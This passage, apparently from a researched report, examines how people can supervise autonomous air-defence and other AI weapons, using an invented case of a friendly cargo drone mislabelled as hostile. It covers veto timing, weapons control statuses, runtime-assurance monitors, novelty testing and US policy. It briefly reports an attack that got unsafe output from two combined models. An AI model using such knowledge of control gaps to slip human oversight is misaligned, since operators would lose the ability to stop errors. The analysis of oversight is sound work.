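Santoro's monitors could do this job, so he and Scharre disagree less than they might seem to. But the monitors need time between errors. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* says armed forces have a reason to keep people in the decision as a fail-safe, because friendly fire could happen too fast for humans to intervene. At such speeds, however, a person on the loop would be too late, and only human approval before each shot could prevent the repeated errors.

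### Responsibility

An article in War on the Rocks groups the usual arguments for human control under safety, precision, responsibility and dignity. The arguments from safety and precision depend largely on whether people reduce errors. Someone who accepts that a machine is more accurate could still argue from responsibility that a person should decide to kill and answer for it. A classifier cannot take responsibility as Ramos did when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

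Scharre, a former soldier, gives an example in which a machine could identify the target correctly and still do the wrong thing. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports his account of meeting a little girl in Afghanistan. He believes that a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have shot her, and asks how anyone could design a robot to distinguish what is legal from what is right. *Handle With Care* (2023) accepts that there are good reasons for the law to let soldiers harm some innocent people, but argues that those reasons do not extend to robots.

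*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that replacing human decision-makers matters even if they are flawed, because the laws of war were designed around human capacities and limitations.

Santoro would spread responsibility among the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI, using the distinctions armed forces already make between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more to blame than one who followed established procedures. This works less well in a situation that nobody foresaw, since everyone involved may have made an honest mistake. But an operator who approved the same attack in good faith might also have made an honest mistake.

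Human decisions have often not led to accountability either. Crootof points out that the law sets a high bar for war crimes, as she thinks it should, but offers no remedy for accidental harm to civilians. The United States called the 2015 strike a "tragic incident" and the 2021 strike a "tragic mistake". Crootof has long argued for ways to compensate victims and increase accountability for accidents in war. These would be useful whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

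It is also unfair to hold people responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make. An operator with 17 seconds and a misleading label might take the blame despite having had little control.

Insisting on a human decision can also cause deaths. In the third case in the table, the override adds 40 errors per 1,000 actions. Someone who values responsibility for its own sake could accept these extra errors, but would have to justify them to the people they harm.

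## Which supervisory roles are feasible?

A supervisor can judge individual engagements only with enough time and independent information, and an air-defence operator often lacks one or the other. People can nearly always help before an engagement, by limiting where and at what the system may fire, or afterwards, by keeping it from repeating an error. But setting limits depends on guessing roughly what could go wrong, and correcting errors may start only after somebody has died. An air base would therefore need several supervisory roles at once, plus a sensible default for when nobody can act.

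### Six roles compared

The last column applies each role to the cargo drone's first delivery.

| Role | Time and information needed | Unfamiliar situations it can catch | How it fails | The cargo drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each engagement | Seconds to minutes per target; independent information about it | Any the person has evidence of | Approval becomes routine, or delay lets an attacker through | Safe until an operator trusts the label and approves |
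| Veto single engagements | The same information, before launch | The same | The system fires if the person is late or unsure | Safe only if the operator acts before launch |
| Set limits beforehand | Hours or days; knowledge of local traffic and of the system | Any that fall outside the limits, even if nobody foresaw them | The limits miss a case, or an enemy exploits them | Safe if a rule protects its route |
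| Change the mode | Minutes; a sign that conditions have changed | Changes that affect many tracks, such as snow | The sign comes late, or the crew loses track of the mode | Safe if someone reports the new type before it flies |
| Watch for drift | Many engagements; their true outcomes | Repeated errors | The first errors still happen, and rare ones stay hidden | Probably lost; later ones may be safe |
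| Review before further use | Days or weeks; recordings and wreckage | Errors that left evidence | Nobody learns of the error, or the lesson never reaches crews | Lost; later ones should be safe |

Approval and veto need the same information, but operators can veto in more than one way. In the US Army's 2020 air-defence manual, the order "engage hold" stops a Patriot in automatic mode from engaging a particular track, but missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if technically possible.

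Engage hold could save the cargo drone even from a system that fires early. In the earlier example, the phone call and the veto took 64 seconds, but such a system could launch 32 seconds after the label appeared. An operator who put the track on engage hold first would need about 19 seconds: 10 to notice the label, 5 to decide and 4 for the command to take effect. They could then phone the logistics office while the system went on defending the base against everything else. The operator would need only to doubt the label to order the hold. The Army uses the order mainly to avoid firing twice at one target, so crews would probably have to practise using it this way.

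The rate at which operators approve a system's recommendations doesn't show how well they supervise it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators approve more recommendations as a system improves, but also as approving becomes a habit. An approval rate of 99% could have either cause. The paper recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. Even a reasonable number of rejections doesn't show that operators reject the right recommendations. Testers can find that out only by including errors they know about.

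### Limits of place, time and target

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, proposes a checklist for staffs who plan to use autonomous weapons. Staffs would specify flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. They would also restrict target types, perhaps differently for each phase of an operation. For example, a commander might forbid attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones.

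These limits are not equally reliable in an unfamiliar situation. The system can apply a limit on place or time without recognising anything, because it needs only its position and a clock. A limit on target type usually depends on the classifier. If the model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, a rule against attacking ambulances won't prevent an attack on it.

Limits on place and time also reduce how many unfamiliar objects a weapon encounters, even when nobody knows what those objects are. Suppose one vehicle of a type missing from the training data appears per hour in every 10 square kilometres. A loitering weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for two hours will encounter ten of them on average. If the commander limits it to 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it will encounter an average of one every two flights.

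At the air base, the commander could forbid the system to fire at anything slow in the delivery corridor between 14:00 and 14:20. Air-defence units already do something similar, which the Army calls procedural identification, to separate airspace users by features such as location, altitude, heading and time. An enemy who learned the schedule could attack along the corridor, but it would be open for only 1.4% of the day, and the base could vary the times.

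Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest adding a safety margin by designing the system for a wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet in use. They also suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of that range, but acknowledge that the edge may be hard to detect. A margin works well for wind speed or visibility, but is harder to define for types of aircraft.

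Deveraux argues from these early decisions that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. He would redefine the loop so that no weapon could count as outside human control. But "the loop" would then no longer distinguish a weapon that someone can stop from one that nobody can. A commander may be responsible for both, but people can correct a mistake after launch only if they can stop the weapon.

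An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that following a checklist, or having a kill switch that nobody will ever touch, is not meaningful control, and that the user should be present, conscious and undistracted. A checklist filled in last week can't account for a new type of drone that started flying this morning, but an attentive operator with 17 seconds and no flight schedule can't do much about it either. A better checklist would state the assumptions behind each limit, such as "no new friendly aircraft types", and name the person who must tell the crew when one stops being true.

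### Weapons control status

Air-defence commanders already adjust how freely their units may fire through an order called the weapons control status. The US Army's manual gives three:

- Under **weapons hold**, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- Under **weapons tight**, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
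- Under **weapons free**, they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

A commander can apply a status to a weapon system, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft. The base could therefore set the status to "hold" for slow drones and keep it at "tight" for missiles.

Weapons tight differs from weapons free in protecting objects that nobody can identify. But an unfamiliar object doesn't always appear as unidentified. The classifier has labelled the cargo drone an attack drone, so if the software's label counts as identification, the system may fire under weapons tight as well. Handwritten criteria may not help, since the Army's examples allow crews to declare an aircraft hostile if it appears to be in an attack posture or fails to return the right friendly code. A cargo drone with a broken transponder could meet both criteria.

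The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes governing autonomous weapons by the same three statuses. Blaze Media (2026) attributes it to Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Thibeau would allow tight or free in the Taiwan Strait during a declared war, where he expects little civilian traffic and easily recognised warships. He would require hold in the crowded streets of Tehran, so that a person authorises each attack.

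This has advantages because crews know the terms, the status can change with conditions, and a named commander is responsible for it. The proposal also counters the view that every weapon needs the same level of human control, since a mistake is much more likely in some places than others.

Weapons control statuses work less well in situations that nobody expected. The commander chooses a status according to how hard it should be to tell targets apart, and that expectation is often wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The commander might expect this to be easy in the strait, until a ferry full of evacuees sails through at night. Thibeau replies to doubts about commanders' judgement by noting that we already trust them to set the same statuses for human crews. But crews under weapons tight can use their own knowledge to identify a target, while a machine relies on a classifier that may have the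 same flaw in every copy, so the same status can give much less protection.

Hold also has an exception for self-defence. Thibeau includes it in his definition but omits it when he says that hold in Tehran would require a person to authorise each attack. The exception matters because the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed it was under attack. If an autonomous system could invoke self-defence, whether the exception applied would depend on how the system itself labelled the object. Someone would have to remove the exception for the machine or limit it to things the radar can measure, such as a fast object on a collision course.

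Operators also have to change the status or mode at the right time. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how the operator of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can switch on automatic targeting when too many missiles approach at once. Pressure pushes crews towards more automation, but they may need less in unfamiliar conditions, and a mass attack with new weapons would create both needs at once. A crew may also misunderstand what a mode does. The director of the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 gave an order without realising how the system would act on it in automatic mode.

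### Watching for drift and reviewing errors

Supervisors who can't tell which engagements were wrong can still watch the system's overall pattern, as Santoro suggests. Suppose the base's system follows 200 tracks on a quiet day and labels 2% of them hostile, or about four. Twelve hostile labels would occur by chance on only about one quiet day in a thousand. That would be a good reason to investigate, but the cause could be snow on the sensors or a real attack. One cargo drone labeled hostile each day would raise the count only from four to five, which nobody would notice.

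Supervision is harder when the system can change. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Such agents may keep a memory between sessions. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the picture of the battlefield across shifts. It passes on its inferences along with what the sensors observed, and the relieving officer can't tell which is which. The agent's behaviour may have changed since testing, but nobody has updated the software, so nothing prompts a new test.

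One remedy they discuss is a frozen twin, a copy of the system kept unchanged since certification. Testers regularly give both versions the same sample of live inputs and compare the answers. This can reveal changes in the system but not in the world. If the base's classifier had a frozen twin, both would call the cargo drone an attack drone.

A review after an error can catch what the twin misses, because investigators may find the wreckage and the flight schedule. Deveraux recommends investigators with technical expertise and a mishap database like the one used for aviation safety. The history of Patriot supports having a database, since testers knew about faults that the Army never passed on to crews. The next drone is still at risk if the system carries on as before during the review. The base could put slow drones on weapons hold until the review ends, accepting a weaker defence against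 hostile ones.

### Fallback actions

The system needs a fallback action for when it flags an object as unfamiliar or gets no reply to a request for human input. Its designers and commanders have to choose that action beforehand. The system could hold fire, hand the decision to a person, return to base, or switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, published by a NATO-accredited centre, Scherrenburg describes missile defences that can fire by themselves once every subsystem shows green. He warns that this is risky when circumstances fall outside the preset parameters or the limits of the training. Green lights for the radar and launcher show that the equipment works, but not that the software was trained on objects like the one detected. A novelty detector could add another light, but the system would still need a planned response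 when that light turned red.

Handing over control works if a person is available and has enough time, but it may just move the problem to someone who knows less. Under Army procedure, when a battery loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules and status. That commander has also just lost the best source of information about friendly flights.

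Returning to base suits a drone that can still navigate but is no use to a missile battery. It is also risky, because the base's defences may mistake a drone that returns early and unannounced for an attacker.

### Why holding fire isn't always safe

Holding fire seems cautious, but it can let an attacker through. To compare the risks, let *p* be the probability that a target is hostile, C_w the cost of hitting a friend and C_m the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_w, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_m. Firing is better when

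p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If hitting a friend is four times as bad as missing an attacker, the system should fire only when *p* is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. For a fast object heading for a crowded ship, missing an attacker may instead be four times as bad as hitting a friend, which lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If *p* is 50%, holding fire then has four times the expected harm of firing. A rule that always held fire at unfamiliar objects would be wrong here, and an enemy could exploit it by making missiles look unfamiliar.

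Holding fire is also safer if the base has other defences. Suppose a last-ditch gun destroys 70% of attackers that get past the missiles. Holding fire then does only 30% as much harm on average, and in the 4:1 case the threshold rises from 80% to about 93%.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate *p* is. If the system treats its 98% for the cargo drone as the probability that the drone is hostile, it will fire, because 98% is above 80%. That figure may be wrong for two reasons.

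Hostile aircraft may be rarer than they were in the training data. Suppose half the training tracks were hostile. If the system correctly gave a track a 98% probability of being hostile under those conditions, the radar data favoured "hostile" by 49 to 1. If only 1 track in 100 near the base is hostile, the odds before seeing the radar data are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%, so the system should now hold fire on the same radar data.

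Engineers can make that correction if they know how common attacks are, but they can't as easily correct for evidence that may mean something different for an unfamiliar object. The Air Force's targeting program was about 90% confident but right about 25% of the time. If *p* is really 25%, and the losses are 4 for wrongly firing and 1 for wrongly holding fire, firing has an expected loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3, while holding fire has an expected loss of 0.25. The system would choose to fire, even though the expected loss is 12 times higher, and would appear to have followed the rule.

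Sometimes people can only estimate that *p* lies between, for example, 10% and 90%. A commander could then compare the worst cases. If wrongly firing does 4 units of harm and wrongly holding fire does 1, the expected harm could reach 3.6 from firing and 0.9 from holding fire, so holding fire is safer. If the harms are reversed, firing is safer. This method is crude, and a phone call is better when there is time for one. But the commander can apply it in advance, without trusting the classifier's percentage. The base could hold fire on unfamiliar slow drones while friendly ones are flying, and the ship could fire at unfamiliar fast objects on a collision course.

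### Switching to a simpler controller

The fourth fallback is runtime assurance. A learned controller runs the system most of the time, while a monitor checks whether the controller is about to break a safety rule. If so, the monitor switches to a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Similarly, software in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes over from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

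The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone must not leave a permitted area. If it flies at speed v, the backup can slow it at a rate a, and the switch takes t seconds, the monitor must act when the distance to the boundary falls to

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a half-second delay, the stopping distance d is 25 + 250 = 275 metres. The monitor doesn't need to identify why the drone is heading for the boundary, or whether the situation is familiar. Runtime assurance is therefore one of the few safeguards that can work against an error nobody anticipated, provided the drone can still determine its own position.

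Firing decisions are harder. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers verify a policy before deployment and software then blocks any proposed action that violates it. The software could ensure that the air-defence system never fires into the delivery corridor during the permitted window, but not that it never fires at a friend, because that would require identifying who is a friend. Richard and colleagues accept that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything engineers can prove.

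The classifier also has no simple, verified substitute. A backup rule such as "fire only at objects faster than 200 metres per second" would spare the cargo drone, but it would let every slow attack drone through. The rule might still be the right fallback for a base whose main threat is missiles.

### Practising for the unexpected

An operator who only monitors the system may be unable to take over. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For an air-defence crew, this suggests that regular practice at identifying tracks with the labels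 switched off would do more for the most important skill than practice at firing by hand.

Including surprises in training seems to help too. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had one group of pilots practise varied, unpredictable scenarios while another group knew what to expect. The first group did better in a later surprise test. This fits Hawley's report that Patriot crews had problems when a test departed from the script. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt also suggests changing the tempo of simulations before an operation to keep operators alert and engaged.

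DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested machines in a similar way. Its *SAIL-ON* programme aimed to build AI that could adapt to changes such as an enemy's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain. Researchers sorted possible changes into eight levels, from new objects to new rules and goals, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how the evaluators kept a library of about 45 to 50 changes, hid most of them from the developers and introduced them partway through a series of games. Each AI had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

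In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues report how well their program played Monopoly. In each trial it played 100 games against three simple opponents, and a change appeared in one game and stayed for the rest. Detection counted only if the program had raised no false alarm beforehand. These are the results for the changes that the evaluators rated hard.

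| Change | Detected | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New class of object or action | 48% | 29% |
| Changed values, such as rents | 75% | 62% |
| Rearranged board or property sets | 32% | 82% |

The program detected rearranged boards least often but played well on them. It detected new classes more often but played far worse on them. The next-best team's program noticed new classes only 24% of the time but won 43% of its games. So noticing a change and coping with it are different skills, and testing one reveals little about the other. Monopoly is very different from air defence, and the program was an early one that used a hand-built method to value each position. Navy researchers later tried to apply the approach to military simulations. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, map possible military surprises onto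 the programme's categories so that they can run such tests.

Language-model agents have the same weakness. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven models computer tasks, then secretly changed something that a successful solution had relied on, such as making a folder read-only. Every task remained solvable. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5, the best model on the original tasks, fell from 97% to 75%. The agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant, and the weaker ones tended to repeat what had already failed.

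Telling the agents what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that a supervisor of planning software could also brief it on changes. A person who knows that a bridge is down may achieve more by telling the software than by checking each plan for routes that cross the bridge. The supervisor of the base's classifier cannot brief it this way and has to change the rules around it instead. Singh and colleagues also found that training on changed tasks improved performance on new ones, much as varied practice helped the pilots.

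### Staffing, and testing crew and system together

The US Army divides control of air-defence fire into five functions: managing the battle, keeping the air picture clear, identifying objects, controlling weapons and maintaining the flow of information. One person may perform several functions when the pace allows, and units may combine identification with fire control in light to moderate combat. This is sensible for workload, but the cargo drone may well arrive on a quiet night, when the same person identifies it and decides whether to fire, with nobody else checking.

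A second person is most useful when they have different information. At the base, they could follow the flight schedule and identify slow aircraft before seeing the system's label.

Designers can look for weaknesses in this teamwork before they build anything. Larwood and colleagues map every point at which a person and a machine exchange information, then ask how each exchange could fail. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, but under unusual conditions the controllers need too long to understand the recommendation. They may then start ignoring the software, or accept its advice without understanding it. This method can reveal problems cheaply, but it can't measure how often they will happen.

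Finding out which supervisory roles are feasible requires testing the crew and the system together, and there is little evidence of this kind for the newest systems. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices for agentic command systems, but did not assess whether people can supervise these systems, because that requires experiments with people, which the testing literature they reviewed doesn't cover. Testing each part separately isn't enough even when all the parts are software. They cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but from the two combined 43% of the time.

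A convincing test would need many surprises. If a crew catches 29 unfamiliar errors out of 29, testers can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of errors like those. If the crew misses one, testers need 46 attempts to reach the same confidence, which is about the size of SAIL-ON's library. Testers can restart software from the same point and run a surprise again, but a crew will remember a surprise it has seen, so testers would need new surprises or several crews. They would also have to hide the surprises among many ordinary tracks. Otherwise the crew would learn to stop everything, and testers couldn't measure how often it stopped a correct engagement.

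## What do laws and military policies require of the supervisor?

Most rules on autonomous weapons require that a person can exercise judgement over the use of force, and some also require armed forces to train that person. Very few require evidence that the person can catch an error they were not warned about, or that the system will behave predictably in a situation its developers did not foresee. An air base could therefore comply with current American policy and still shoot down a cargo drone by mistake.

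### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level varies across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

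The primer adds that human judgement means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who considers the local air traffic before switching on an air-defence system may therefore have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody reviews individual targets.

Some flexibility is sensible, since an operator with 17 seconds can't do what one with 82 can. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague for this kind of reason. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any weapon fails the standard.

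Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, and it sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The official may have been describing how the armed forces use their weapons.

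The directive's other requirements are more specific. The table applies them to the cargo drone's first delivery.

| Requirement | What it demands | The cargo drone |
|---|---|---|
| The services certify that operators have had training, and make sure they understand the system's limitations | A capable person | Helps if the training covers new types of aircraft |
| The display shows the system's status and which actions are the operator's and which the system's | A capable person | Shows the mode, but not the flight schedule |
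| The weapon works as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | A predictable system | Testers can't include a drone that does not exist yet |
| The weapon completes engagements within the intended time and area, or stops or asks the operator | A predictable system | No effect, because the drone is within both |
| The service monitors for changes that call for new tests | An organisation that notices change | Could save the drone if someone reports the new type |

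The rule about displays addresses a real cause of accidents, including the loss of the F/A-18 to a Patriot in 2003.

The directive's rule about time and area includes a fallback action, which suits a loitering weapon that has searched for too long or flown too far. A commander can add other limits that the weapon can measure, such as a minimum visibility. But nothing in the directive requires a weapon to stop or request human input because a target is unfamiliar.

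Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a learned system on new data. That would help the second cargo drone more than the first. The directive allows for some errors, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This is reasonable, because people can also die when a system holds fire. But someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and nobody knows the actual rate for unfamiliar objects.

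### The exemption for defensive weapons

Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if a human is on the loop and the weapons target equipment and not people. The air base's system would probably be exempt.

So the directive allows a supervisor to replace senior review in the situations where the supervisor has the least time. Two plausible reasons are that armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons and that a slow approval could leave troops undefended. But Patriot is a supervised defensive weapon, and its crews did not prevent the two shootdowns in 2003.

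Exempt weapons must still meet the general requirements on judgement, testing and training, but they do not go through the senior review, an independent check before fielding. In that review, officials verify that the services have demonstrated that the weapon's displays, procedures and training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test of the crew and the system together. The officials also verify that someone will watch for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon. The general rules require monitoring of the weapon's design and environment but do not mention data inputs, which may change first for a learned system.

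Taken literally, the directive's definition requires these weapons to be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. A system that fires 32 seconds after labelling the cargo drone doesn't give that ability to an operator who needs 64 seconds. However, the directive sets no test of whether operators can notice a failure in time.

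Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, because a person selects the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance flight found 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one. The directive's glossary says that a model of tank is not a specific target group, so a drone that attacked any tank of the right model would exceed what the operator approved. The drone may be unable to identify which tanks belonged to the formation.

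### What the January 2026 memo changed

The US requirement for human judgement, set out in Directive 3000.09, appears to remain in force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that a Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. But the public text of that memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, mentions neither the directive nor human judgement, and leaving a directive out of a memo does not cancel it. The memo was issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. In March the Congressional Research Service still described the directive as US policy, and in June the president ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would have made little sense if the memo had replaced it. The memo's classified annex could address the requirement.

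Human Rights Watch has better grounds for its wider worry that the memo weakens safeguards. The memo lists testing and evaluation among possible "blockers" to remove, and tells officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with its goals. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those in the directive, which is a policy.

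The directive itself lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress of such a waiver within 30 days, giving its reason and expected length. The law covers waivers "under" the directive, so it may not cover one from the new board.

The memo also calls for the Pentagon to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. With each new model, crews would lose what they had learned about where the old one fails. For weapons, the 30-day deadline conflicts with the directive's requirement to test any changes made after the first operational tests. Frequent replacement is probably a bigger problem for planning software, which is more likely to use commercial models and which the directive does not cover.

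The memo also led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, by requiring "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and he soon signed a deal with OpenAI that accepted the new terms. Under such terms, a supplier can't demand more supervision than law and policy already require, so the vagueness of "appropriate" matters more. Anthropic's limit would have left open many questions about a human on the loop, since an operator who has a veto but no time to use it is arguably still involved.

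### Is the directive still in force?

On 5 June, President Trump signed the order to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on 3 September. No new version has become public, and Military Times still treated the 2023 directive as current when reporting on a hearing that month, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force as of December. The Pentagon may have changed it without a public announcement, since the law only requires it to tell the defence committees about changes.

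The June order could eventually require more of the machine. It states that military AI must be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The directive's principle of reliability requires testing only within a system's defined uses. The order therefore comes closer to requiring predictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't specify how good the performance must be or how to measure it.

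A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September may affect air bases sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should also finish legal reviews within 10 days and grant interim approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. This makes sense if hostile drones are arriving while bases wait for approval. But a safety review at one base reveals little about the risk to friendly traffic at another, and a new type of cargo drone can join that traffic without any change to the weapon. For such differences to justify a new review, reviewers would have to count a change in the surrounding traffic as material.

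Existing monitoring rules also depend on people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February. The directive requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April.

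### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill that would put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, give controllers adequate monitoring data and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

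The repository could help information about known faults reach crews, which did not happen with Patriot. It could even record a near miss, such as an operator saving the cargo drone at the last moment. The requirement for manual control is less useful by itself because the operator still needs time and independent information. According to NOTUS, the bill also requires appropriate human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but does not explain what that judgement would look like. This requirement would extend the principle to decision-support systems. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by giving the human role a legal basis.

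These provisions were still proposals in the autumn, and there is no public sign that they had become law by early December. The Arms Control Association called the Senate text's passage uncertain. The House committee's version is less detailed and would direct the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that a related Senate proposal, for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, was not yet in a final bill. The Senate text relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

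In September Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system. The experiments on automation bias support her. Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment, not only how autonomous it is. He also warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation, which would limit the value of the records the Senate bill requires.

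Military Times connects the testimony to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. The building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. US military investigators said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not published its findings or said whether AI helped to choose the target. NOTUS reports that outdated data may have been to blame. If so, a novelty detector might not have flagged the building, and an officer reviewing the target with the same data would have had no reason to object. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's yearly reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which would at least give investigators a way to find repeated errors.

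### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. They must direct attacks only at military targets, take feasible precautions such as verifying the target, and not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

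None of these rules requires a human on the loop, but an unpredictable weapon makes them harder to follow. The protocol forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A learned system that recognises tanks well in the desert is not such a weapon, so it could pass a legal review. But a commander who uses it in a snow-covered town, with no evidence of how it performs there, may be making an indiscriminate attack. The commander must also estimate civilian harm before attacking, and an error rate measured in the desert is a poor basis for that estimate.

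The protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty has little effect when the operator can't tell that anything is wrong. The commander's earlier decision to rely on an operator who had neither the time nor the information to notice may then be more important legally.

The ambulance carrying fighters can lose its legal protection if people use it to harm the enemy, but normally only after they ignore a warning. Someone has to give that warning and judge the response, which a classifier can't do. The law of armed conflict protects the cargo drone much less, because it chiefly protects civilians, the wounded and others who are not fighting. An air base that destroys its own side's uncrewed supply drone by mistake probably hasn't broken that law. Protection against friendly fire comes mainly from safety rules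 and military policy.

### Britain and the UN negotiations

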